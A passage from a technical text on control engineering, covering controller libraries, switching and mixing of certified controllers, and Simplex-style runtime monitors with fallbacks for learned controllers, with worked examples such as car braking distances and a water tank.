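Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of algorithms and actions. Their example has four actions and two algorithms. One algorithm picks the best action 80% of the time and the other 20%. At first, both learners choose at random. The action learner picks the best action with probability 1/4 = 0.25. The algorithm learner uses each algorithm half the time, so the better one contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to its probability of picking the best action and the weaker one contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, for a total of 0.5. With enough training, the algorithm learner always uses the better algorithm and levels off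 at 0.8, while the action learner approaches 1.

The threshold comes entirely from that first random choice. If an algorithm picks the best action with probability p, the algorithm learner initially picks it with probability at least p/|X|. This bound exceeds 1/|A| exactly when p > |X|/|A|.

The rest of the theorem needs an assumption about learning. Tavares and colleagues assume that after l iterations each learner makes its best choice with probability

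1 − 1/(ξ + e^(βl))

where ξ sets the starting point and β the speed. This curve rises smoothly to 1. If β is 0.01 for both learners in the example, the bound guarantees the algorithm learner's lead for about 51 iterations, by which time each learner's figure is 0.5.

Tavares and colleagues tested the learners on simulated problems with a single state and random rewards, usually with 100 actions and 25 algorithms. They ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 iterations for each setting. The lead lasted longer with more actions, better algorithms or more algorithms, although the benefit of more algorithms levelled off. They drew each algorithm's quality at random, so larger sets were more likely to contain a very good one. Adding poor controllers to a library would not have this effect.

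They then trained a selector to play a simplified real-time strategy game, where a player may have more than 10⁵⁰ possible actions in a single state. The selector chose among six scripts, such as one that builds heavy units and attacks. It won over 80% of its games against each of five strong programs, but it did significantly better than the best single script, at the 1% level they had set, against only one of them. Still, its users did not need to know the right script in advance. The experiment does not test the theorem, because the game has too many actions for them to have trained an action learner for comparison.

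The theorem is also limited for physical plants because it counts only the single best action. With the original electricity price, the best command for the tank at 3.5 metres lowers the level by 0.39 metres. Neither base controller issues that command, so p is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the brisk controller's total cost is only 4% above the minimum.

### When more training makes the selector worse

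Real learning curves often look very different from the one in the theorem. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained a selector to adjust a search program as it ran. They saved the selector's policy every 2,000 steps and compared each saved policy with a good rule derived from theory. On one problem size, 29% of all saved policies came close to that rule. The share was only 18% for the second half of training and 9% for the last quarter, so a designer who kept the final policy would probably have discarded a better one.

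Their results also show that learning can account for much more of the shortfall than the fixed set does. On the largest problem, the selector could use only nine settings. Rounding the theory-derived rule to these nine raised the cost from 6.278 to 6.298, which is within the noise. A standard learner restricted to the same settings achieved a cost of 8.615 at best, about 2.87 above the best known policy's cost of about 5.750. With a rescaled reward, a learner using the same nine settings found a policy that cost 6.165. At least 2.45 of the standard learner's shortfall therefore came from learning, and at most 0.42 from the restriction.

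Nguyen and colleagues traced the trouble mainly to too little exploration. Adding more random choices barely helped. Automatically adjusting the reward to encourage exploration worked much better, as did giving distant rewards the same weight as immediate ones. A second learning method, PPO, never found a good policy, even after they tuned it extensively.

The theorem's prediction can therefore fail in two ways. The selector may not reach the limit set by its library, and the unrestricted learner may never overtake it. A flat learning curve doesn't prove that the selector has reached its limit. Designers should save policies throughout training, pick the best on one set of tests and measure it on another, because the best score among hundreds of policies may be partly luck.

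Restricting a learner does not always make its task easier. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), learners that could set only one variable of the next waypoint, leaving the rest to an optimiser, had lower scores and more variation between training runs than learners that could set two.

### How many controllers to include

If designers add a controller and keep the old ones, the best switching policy cannot get worse. How much it improves is usually unknown, but Biedenkapp, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-inspired Parameter Control Benchmarks for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, studied a problem where they could calculate it exactly. A search program tries to complete a string of n bits by flipping some of them and keeping the result if it is no worse. The selector decides how many bits to flip, choosing from a fixed set of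 numbers. For n = 50, the best sets are:

| Size of set | Numbers of bits the selector may flip | Expected running time, divided by n² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 6 | 0.396 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 11 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 19, 50 | 0.388 |

Adding a second option gives about four-fifths of the improvement that eight options give. Which options are included matters as much as how many there are. Choosing among flips of 1, 17 and 33 bits, which are evenly spaced, does much worse than choosing among 1, 2 and 6, because flipping only a few bits is best for most of the search.

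A larger set is also harder to learn. With n = 50 and three to five options, a standard learner matched the best policy within 100,000 steps. With n = 100 and ten or more options, at least a third of training runs made no progress. Biedenkapp and colleagues tested these larger sets only with evenly spaced numbers, so a well-chosen set of ten might be easier to learn.

Exploration on a live plant is slow. Suppose the tank's designers distinguish 100 situations by water level and time of day, and want the selector to try each controller ten times in each. Testing two controllers would take 2,000 half-hours, or about six weeks. Testing a library of 81 would take more than four and a half years. A simulator removes most of this delay. A selector that can replay every controller in a model, like the one Nakamura and colleagues designed, has a regret bound that grows only slowly with the size of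 the library.

Certification also gets harder. With a common Lyapunov function, each new controller adds one inequality to check and rules out some of the matrices P that worked before. Eventually a search may find none, as happened with the wider quadcopter library. If designers instead check every possible switch separately, four controllers require 12 checks and 81 require 6,480.

It therefore makes sense to start with a few very different controllers and add another only where the estimated library shortfall is large. New candidates may become easier to produce. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method in which AI coding agents write explicit control rules and revise them after simulated trials. Engineers could read these rules but would still have to certify them before adding them to a library.

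### Turning a few certified controllers into a continuous range

Designers can also get better performance from a library by letting the selector mix the controllers in it. Mixing is risky in general, as the robot that hit a post showed, but it is provably safe for linear controllers that share the same P.

Suppose the errors z follow ż = Az + Bu and controller i commands u = −Kᵢz. The matrix Kᵢ contains the controller's gains, the numbers by which it multiplies the errors. With controller i in charge, ż = Aᵢz, where Aᵢ = A − BKᵢ. Now let the selector choose weights λᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, and use the gains K = Σλᵢ Kᵢ. Because the weights add up to 1,

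A − BK = Σλᵢ(A − BKᵢ) = Σλᵢ Aᵢ

If every controller satisfies AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q, then

(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) = Σλᵢ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ) ≤ −Σλᵢ Q = −Q

The mixture satisfies the same inequality with the same P, so V falls at least as fast as the certified rate. The inequality applies at each instant separately, so the selector can change the weights arbitrarily often. The weights can come from a neural network, since a softmax output layer always produces non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A similar argument covers controllers that act at intervals, because V is convex, so its value at a weighted average of states is never more than the weighted average of its values at those states.

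For the drone on a line, giving the brisk controller a weight of λ and the gentle one 1 − λ produces the command −(1 + λ)e − (2 + λ)v. Then

V̇ = −2e² − 2v² − 2λ(e + v)²

which falls fast enough for every λ from 0 to 1. When the drone is at rest 0.3 metres from its target, the selector can now choose any acceleration between −0.3 and −0.6 instead of just those two values. The same argument would cover every mixture of the 81 certified quadcopter settings.

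*Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis* (2018) uses the same algebra for uncertain plants. If the same P proves that a controller stabilises each of several possible plants, it also proves that the controller stabilises every weighted average of them.

Mixing controllers can remove much of the library shortfall. In the tank example with expensive electricity, the best mixture uses the gentle controller for the first half-hour and then a gain of K = 0.39, which reduces the shortfall from 0.076 to 0.008. The rest remains because a mixture always lies between its members, and the ideal first command is gentler than the gentle controller's. For the same reason, mixing could not save the tank from the burst pipe or fill it at night.

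Without a common P, two controllers that work well alone can be unstable when mixed. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives an example with three state variables. Either controller alone brings the state to exactly zero within three steps, but averaging their gains makes some states grow by a factor of about 2.24 at every step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*. If a plant has at least two state variables and as many independent commands as state variables, then for almost any linear controller and any fixed weights, there is a second controller that is stable alone but unstable in the mixture.

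### Soft switching between learned experts

Ikemoto (2025), in *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters*, mixes neural-network controllers instead of hand-designed ones. They control a simulated pendulum whose mass and friction are unknown. Ikemoto first trained three expert policies, one for a light pendulum and two for heavy pendulums with different amounts of friction. During operation, the method predicts the next state with a model of each expert's pendulum and compares the weighted average of the predictions with the actual next state. It then shifts weight towards the models that would reduce the error, and uses the same weights to average the experts' commands.

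The method reached the required score on all 380 combinations of mass and friction that Ikemoto tested. A single policy trained across the whole range failed on some, even when it received the true mass and friction as inputs. In another test, the weights adapted when the mass and friction changed abruptly during the run. Once the pendulum was nearly still, friction hardly affected its motion, so the method could not distinguish the two heavy pendulums and gave their experts almost equal weights. A selector that had to pick one expert might have switched rapidly between them.

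On every combination, at least one expert also performed well alone. A selector that always identified the right expert would have passed the same test, so the result does not show that mixing is better than switching. The method assumes that the sensors are noise-free and that the equations of motion are known except for the mass and friction.

Ikemoto points out that the method's regret bound covers only the prediction error, and doesn't guarantee stability or good control. For example, suppose the two controllers with three state variables are experts for the same plant, and both have a perfect model of it. Every prediction is then correct whatever the weights are, so the method leaves them at their starting values of one half each. Its prediction error and regret stay at zero even though the state more than doubles at every step.

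Li and colleagues propose a safer way to mix a learned policy with a stable linear controller. The weight on the learned policy can only decrease, so the linear controller gradually takes over unless the plant settles first. They prove that the plant will settle if the part of its behaviour missing from the linear model is small enough. They tested the method on electric-vehicle charging, using a policy trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Working from home then changed when people charged their cars. On days after the change, the mixture averaged a reward of 1,951, compared with 1,540 for the learned policy alone.

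## Building the fallback and deciding when it takes over

If the library excludes a behaviour, such as filling the water tank at night, engineers can use a learned controller with a fallback. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It requires a proof for the fallback controller and for the monitor that activates it, but not for the learned controller.

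### One decision in the Simplex architecture

While the learned controller is in charge, the same steps repeat at every decision:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the plant by the next decision.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

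From then on, the monitor checks at each decision whether it can hand control back.

The states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe form the recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and that the plant never leaves while the fallback is in charge:

if x is in R, then f(x, fallback's command) is in R

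So R is an invariant set, like the band from 1 to 4 metres for the tank, but only under the fallback. If the plant starts in R, each step follows either a command that the monitor expects to end in R or the fallback, which keeps the plant in R. This safety proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works.

A state can be harmless now and still lie outside R. A car 10 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second has not hit anything, but its brakes cannot stop it in time.

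### When a car has to start braking

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 40 metres from 20 m/s. The recoverable region is the set of states in which the obstacle is at least the stopping distance away.

The monitor can't wait until the car is 40 metres away, because it decides only every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in between. In the worst case, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres before the next decision and reaches 20.2 m/s. From that speed it needs 20.2²/10 = 40.80 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over if the obstacle is closer than

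2.01 + 40.80 = 42.81 metres

If the car holds its speed and the monitor checks at 44 metres and then at 42, the fallback takes over at 42 metres and the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s². The takeover distance should then be 2.01 + 20.2²/5 = 83.62 metres. The monitor still uses 42.8 metres because its proof, though free of errors, assumes stronger braking. It therefore acts about 41 metres too late. Even if the fallback starts braking at exactly 42.8 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 13.6 m/s, or 49 km/h.

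Phan and colleagues describe three ways to decide when the fallback should take over. The monitor can assume the worst possible command, as above, or simulate the command the learned controller has proposed. If the plant is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state the plant might reach and require all to be recoverable. The table shows how such choices change the takeover distance at 20 m/s.

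| What the monitor assumes | Takeover distance |
|---|---|
| Worst command, braking of 5 m/s² | 42.8 m |
| Actual command, which is to hold the speed | 42.0 m |
| Worst command, true speed up to 0.5 m/s above the reading, braking of at least 4.5 m/s² | 49.7 m |
| Worst command, decisions every 0.5 seconds | 54.4 m |
| Worst command, braking of 2.5 m/s² | 83.6 m |

Designers could always assume 2.5 m/s², but on a dry road the fallback would then interrupt the learned controller 41 metres earlier than necessary.

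### Handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, the learned controller stayed off after a takeover until a person switched it back on. Later designs return control automatically, which requires a second rule for when to do so. Reversing the takeover condition does not work well. After 1.2 seconds of braking on the dry road, the car is 21.6 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 14 m/s. The takeover distance at that speed is just under 21.6 metres, so the monitor could return control. If the learned controller then kept the car at that speed, the fallback would have to take over again 0.1 seconds later.

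Phan and colleagues prevent this chattering with a margin. One of their rules simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control to it only if no takeover would occur in that time. The other requires the plant to be at least a set distance from the takeover boundary. They used the distance rule for a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and the learned controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

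With this rule, a fallback that only braked could leave the rover stuck beside an obstacle forever. The fallback therefore stops the rover, turns it in a random safe direction and drives it until it can hand back control. The size of the margin affects how often control switches but not whether the rover is safe.

### Retraining after a takeover

If the learned controller gets control back unchanged, it is likely to repeat its mistake. In Neural Simplex, the learned controller keeps proposing commands while the fallback is in control. The system simulates each proposed command for one step and adds the result to the training data, with a large penalty if the command would have led outside the recoverable region. It also retrains the learned controller at every step until that controller regains control.

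Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting states. The fallback took over in 456 runs and controlled the rover for about 71,000 steps in total, giving the learned controller about as many updates. They then tested the versions of the learned controller from before and after these updates, without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting states. The number of runs that would have needed a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

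They report that three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. That comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the method updated the controller only 71,000 times but recorded data at every step of all 10,000 runs, probably more than a million steps. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout, so the tests do not measure how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings.

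In another experiment, Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained a learned controller for insulin delivery, where the only available fallback is to switch the pump off. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The safety proof holds throughout retraining because it doesn't depend on the learned controller, though a regulator may still want to review the new version. The fallback has to stay in place after retraining, since 8 of the 1,000 rover tests still required a takeover.

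The penalty proved essential when Phan and colleagues compared it, on a simulated pendulum, with training in which the learner recorded only the fallback's replacement command. Controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with the penalty completed all 1,000 tests of 500 steps without proposing one. A learner trained only on replacements gets no evidence that its unsafe commands were worse, as also happens with a shield that replaces commands. The fallback would still keep the plant safe, but it would have to be in control much of the time.

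Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, found a milder form of this dependence. They trained a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic, with a rule-based emergency brake as the fallback. The learner lost 25 points each time the brake activated. In the runs they present, the controller trained with this penalty slowed down for the other car without triggering the brake. A second controller, trained without the penalty, relied on the emergency brake to give way, which brought the car to an abrupt stop. They show only a few runs, but the result agrees with the pendulum experiment.

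### Checking an unverified backup at run time

Proving that a fallback is safe can be the hardest part of the design, especially for a nonlinear plant. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof by checking the fallback's plans while the plant runs.

At each decision, the learned controller proposes one command. An unverified backup controller then adds further commands that should take the plant somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely, such as parked at the roadside. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the calculation takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

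For the car, a plan might be to hold the speed for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. With 44 metres left, this plan needs 42 metres, so the monitor accepts it. If the learned controller then proposes to accelerate with 42 metres left, the new plan would need 42.8 metres, so the monitor rejects it and continues with the stored plan, which is now to brake. The stored plan has always passed the check, so the plant stays safe as long as the first plan was safe and the model is accurate. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

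They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards each other from around a circle. The backup used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the run-time check and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the minimum separation was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15. The check also reduced unnecessary diversions. With four aircraft, the networks alone diverted them widely and kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked system let them pass 1,600 feet apart and stay closer to their intended routes.

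Computing time limits this approach. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time, and the monitor made a decision every two seconds. In that time, one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each. A half-turn takes a minute even at the highest rate the networks recommend, so a real system would need faster or parallel computation. If the simulation ran out of time, the stored plan would take over, which would keep the aircraft safe but cause needless takeovers.

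The check also relies on an accurate model. On the wet road, the monitor would have approved and stored a braking plan that could not work. Mehmood and colleagues' method can account for known uncertainty by checking every state the plant might reach. For seven simulated robots, this took about 2 milliseconds per plan.

### Learning when to take over

If the fallback takes over only when a short simulation of the learned controller ends in an accident, it can take over too late. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) prove this with a three-state example in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. The car, for example, needs 40 metres to stop, but a monitor that looks one second ahead would not detect a collision until the obstacle was about 21 metres away.

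Taking over at the edge of the recoverable region is safe, but Miller and colleagues show that it can be too cautious. The region depends only on what the fallback can do. Suppose the learned controller can steer round the obstacle and the fallback can only brake. The monitor then interrupts at 42.8 metres even if the learned controller was about to change lanes safely.

They therefore train the takeover rule itself by reinforcement learning. The rule earns 1 point for each step in which the untrusted controller is in charge and loses a very large number of points if the plant becomes unsafe. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor of 0.995 per step, so even using the untrusted controller forever would earn only 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200 points. For runs of 400 steps, the penalty is

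200 / 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1,485

Even if the accident happens at the very end, the penalty still outweighs the 200 points. Any rule that causes an accident therefore has a negative total, so a best rule with a total of zero or more must be safe.

This proof applies to the best possible rule, but training only approximates that rule. Miller and colleagues tested the networks after each round of training and chose the best performer among those that had been safe. The table compares how often the untrusted controller was in charge under the learned rule and under a monitor that computes every state the plant could reach.

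| Simulated task | Learned takeover rule | Reachable-state monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another at a set distance | 54% | 12% |
| Vehicle following a leader on a curve | 53% | 36% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft following a leader near buildings | 89% | 65% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 47% | 54% |

The learned rule gave the untrusted controller more time in control in three of the five tasks. It also decided in 3 to 6 milliseconds, while the other monitor needed 876 milliseconds for the four aircraft. Neither caused an accident in 100 random scenarios per task, although a test of this size cannot rule out a failure rate of about 3%. On the curve without an obstacle, the learned rule let the follower come closer to a collision, with a smallest time to impact of 86 milliseconds, compared with 153 under the other monitor.

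Using a neural network in the monitor brings back the original difficulty of verifying a learned component, since the monitor is one of the two parts that engineers must verify in Simplex. A safer design would keep a verified monitor as the final check and let the learned rule only trigger takeovers earlier than the monitor would. That would prevent accidents caused by the network, but it would give up the extra freedom that Miller and colleagues wanted for the untrusted controller.

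### Several fallbacks for one robot

Another way to interrupt less often is to enlarge the recoverable region by providing more than one fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues did this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Its two fallbacks drive at 1 and 1.5 metres per second, and the slower one can recover from more states.

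Before operation, the method computes a recoverable region for each fallback and each range of path curvature. As the robot drives, the monitor uses only the regions for the curvature ahead, so a sharp bend elsewhere on the route does not shrink the region on a straight stretch. The monitor accepts a learned command if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. After a takeover, control may switch to another fallback only if that fallback has a shorter guaranteed recovery time. Only finitely many such switches can occur, which rules out chattering between fallbacks. Control returns to the learned controller once a Lyapunov function falls below a set value.

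In 4,000 simulated runs with a matching model, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead always kept the robot within 1 metre of its path, even with the unverified controller's steering reversed for three seconds. Having both fallbacks available let the unverified controller deviate slightly further before a takeover, by an average of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one was available.

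The real robot behaved very differently. Jäger and colleagues drove it in circles of three sizes while injecting faults and measured the largest deviation for each prediction horizon.

| Prediction horizon | Slower fallback only | Faster fallback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

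The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so a one-step prediction that was provably sufficient in the model failed by 10 metres on the robot. With a horizon of 0.5 seconds, either fallback alone kept the robot within the limit. With both available, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 takeovers, when control went straight to the faster fallback. Having both fallbacks had helped in simulation, but at this horizon it was less safe on the robot than having only one.

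A horizon of 0.75 seconds prevented violations in all 70 takeovers, but it was chosen by trial and error and no proof supports it. A longer horizon can compensate for a modelling error only up to a certain size. In the braking example, predicting 0.5 seconds ahead moves the takeover from 42.8 to 54.4 metres, which is enough if the real braking is at least 3.9 m/s². If it is only 2.5 m/s², the horizon would need to be about 1.5 seconds.

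Jäger and colleagues also tested the system on an urban route with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. With a horizon of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs and needed about one brief takeover per run. The monitor took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

### Sharing perception between the learned and safety layers

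A monitor for a self-driving car also has to find obstacles. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a laser scanner and a simple geometric program do this separately from the neural network. The program provably detects any stationary obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, which sets a maximum speed from which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked beside the road.

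In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the safety layer use the neural network's lane markings. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues show that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the network output used by the safety layer neither feeds into the network's obstacle detection nor depends on it. If the safety layer used something that obstacle detection also uses, such as a preprocessed image, a single fault could cause both to miss an obstacle.

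In one set of simulations, the neural network's detection of an obstacle in the neighbouring lane was suppressed. The earlier safety design completed only 1 of 10 runs because it usually braked to a stop, while the new one completed 7 of 10. Neither collided. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed in all 10 runs, while both safety designs stopped the car in time in every run.

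This gain comes with a higher accident risk when two faults occur together. Suppose a lane-marking fault causes an accident by itself 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time without protection from the safety layer, and a lane-marking fault misleads the safety layer half the time. If both faults occur together, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give an accident probability of 20% for the earlier design, 56% for the new one and 92% with no safety layer. They exclude this combination from both designs' guarantees and assume that all sensors work. But in their test system, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so glare or fog might well cause both faults at once.

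Before overriding the learned planner, the safety layer can also send it the missed obstacle's details, request a new plan, and check that plan. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way instead of stopping in front of the obstacle. This works only if the planner responds before the car reaches its braking distance from the obstacle.

### Needless and late takeovers

Noise, pessimistic models and badly trained controllers can all cause needless takeovers. During one of the circular drives, Jäger and colleagues' monitor activated a fallback for a single decision because the navigation software had just redrawn the path, which made the curvature jump. Such cases will appear as unusually short takeovers in a log that records when each one starts and ends.

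To find longer unnecessary takeovers, engineers can restart a simulation from the state just before each takeover and leave the learned controller in charge. If the plant stays safe, the takeover was probably unnecessary. Engineers can also check how much distance remains after the fallback brakes. A car that had been holding a steady speed on a dry road should stop at most about 3 metres short of the obstacle. If it regularly stops more than 40 metres short, the monitor is set for much weaker brakes than the car has.

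Late takeovers are more dangerous than early ones, and engineers should look for them before an accident happens. The log should contain both the monitor's prediction for the next state and the state that followed. On a dry road, the fallback should slow the car by 0.5 m/s between decisions. If the logged drop is only 0.25 m/s, the braking model overestimates the deceleration by a factor of two, and every takeover at speed will be late. Any hard braking on a test track would reveal this error. Engineers should also record how long each decision takes, since a monitor that misses its deadline acts late even when its model is correct.

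### When the monitor and controller share a wrong measurement

None of these designs works if the learned controller and the monitor rely on the same faulty reading. Suppose a sensor overstates every distance by 10%. When it reads 42.8 metres, the obstacle is 38.9 metres away, and the car hits it at 3.3 m/s even if the brakes work perfectly. The safety margin in the log would look normal until the crash, because the monitor computes it from the same reading.

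Comparing measurements that should agree can reveal the fault. At 20 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle should fall by 2 metres between decisions, but the faulty sensor would show a fall of 2.2. A sensor that always read 4 metres too high would pass this test, since its readings would fall at the right rate. To detect that error, engineers need to log readings from a second distance sensor that works on a different principle and compare the two sets.

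In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that perception components report when they are uncertain or working outside their intended conditions, instead of passing every result on as fact. For the car, the monitor could then use the longest stopping distance and the shortest obstacle distance consistent with the readings. The log should record these limits as well as the best estimates, so engineers can check how often the true distances fell outside the limits.

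### A safe fallback that ends the mission

A car that stops in front of an obstacle and stays there is safe, but it never reaches its destination. A learned planner can also make the destination unreachable without doing anything dangerous, for example by missing a required stop. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested such failures in a driving simulator by injecting faulty commands that would make the car skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use too much of its fuel allowance.

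They ran 108 simulations for each type of monitor. A Simplex monitor that considered only the vehicle's safety detected none of the mission faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that checked whether the car was already breaking a mission rule detected faults in 41% of runs, but the success rate was still 44% because it usually acted too late. Their own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command that would make the vehicle unsafe or the mission impossible. It raised the success rate to 73%.

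The prediction horizon mattered here as well. Lengthening it from one step to four raised the success rate from 52% to 72% and reduced fallback activations from about 17 to about 5 per run. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, with no clear relation to the horizon.

Tsai and Hariri also examined the 30 missions that failed despite their monitor. The fallback took over in all 30, but slowing down and keeping to the lane did not save the mission. In 24 of them the vehicle also broke a driving-safety limit, so this fallback lacked what Simplex requires, a region of states from which it is proven to recover. Detection was late or absent in only 9, which suggests that a better fallback would help more than a better monitor.

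To find such failures, engineers need to log the mission's progress alongside the vehicle's state. At each decision, the log should record which checkpoints remain, the minimum time and fuel needed to complete them, and how much time and fuel are left. If, before any takeover, the remaining fuel drops below the minimum needed, the monitor was too late. If this happens while the fallback is in charge, the fallback is using up the allowance, and the designers should give it a way to make progress, as Phan and colleagues did for the rover.

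## Justifying the controllers and the models behind them

The car hit the obstacle on the wet road because its brakes were weaker than the monitor's proof assumed. A proof cannot establish its own assumptions, so designers have to defend them separately in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use under stated conditions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety cases to systems that use reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

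For a controller library, the argument depends on four claims:

1. Each model matches the plant within a stated error.
2. Some member of the library suits every condition in the operating domain.
3. The members do not share a fault.
4. If the plant departs from the assumptions, the system detects this in time to act.

### Evidence for and against each claim

Engineers can check the water tank's model by subtracting the predicted level from the measured level every half-hour. The designers assumed that this error never exceeds 0.2 metres. A single larger error would disprove this, but each half-hour without one adds only a little support. If the errors were independent, n half-hours without a larger error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of one in the next half-hour is below about 3/n. Even a year without one would therefore be consistent with an average of about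 three a year.

Those errors matter more when the proof has a smaller margin. When the level is at the edge of its band, the gentle controller keeps the level inside the band for errors of up to 0.3 metres, and the brisk one does so for errors of up to 0.75 metres. Designers should report both the error they expect and the error at which the proof fails.

The log must also cover the commands that the proof relies on. Suppose demand varies by only 0.1 metres, but a worn pump delivers 10% less water than the controller requests. At 2.5 metres, the pump only replaces average demand, so the shortfall is 0.08 metres and the total error is at most 0.18 metres. At 1 metre, the brisk controller requests almost twice as much water, and the error can reach 0.255 metres. Months of data from near 2.5 metres would therefore seem to confirm a claim that is false at the edge of the band.

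To show that the library covers the operating domain, designers can divide the domain into small ranges and prove that one controller works throughout each range. In *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, Sun and Jadbabaie (2026) use a test plant whose gain, the strength of its response to a command, may be anywhere from 1 to 40. They cover this range with 21 models, each with a gain 1.2 times the previous one, so the true gain is never more than about 10% from the nearest model. Justifying such a library requires a proof that each controller tolerates a 10% error, and a single gain that no controller can handle would refute the claim of coverage. If a second unknown quantity also needed 21 values, the designers would need 441 models. Even then, the library would cover only the quantities they thought to list, so one built for every possible pump strength would still not cover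 a burst pipe.

Shared faults can make a large library of controllers much less useful than it looks. Suppose each of two controllers fails in 1% of flights. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of flights. If a tenth of each controller's failures come from a shared cause, both fail in about 0.11%, or eleven times as often. According to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), the main concern about shared faults in digital control of nuclear plants is a software fault that every identical copy contains, and the established defence is to use different designs.

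Engineers can support the claim of independence by listing everything the controllers share, including sensors, computers, code and plant models, then injecting a fault into each shared item. A single fault that disables every controller refutes the claim. Both of the tank's controllers read the same gauge, so if it sticks at 2.5 metres, neither corrects the level, and persistently high demand drains the tank below 1 metre within four hours.

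Whether the system detects a fault in time depends on the state of the plant when the fault occurs. Suppose the tank has the third controller, which runs the pump at full power, and the system switches to it as soon as the model error exceeds 0.2 metres. If the pipe bursts when the level is 2.5 metres, the next reading is 1.7 metres under average demand, and full power holds the level there. If the pipe bursts when the level is 1.2 metres and the gentle controller is active, the next reading is 0.66 metres, which is already below the tank's limit. With the gentle controller, the system detects the burst in time only if the level is at least 1.63 metres when the pipe bursts. Engineers can find such thresholds by injecting faults in many states.

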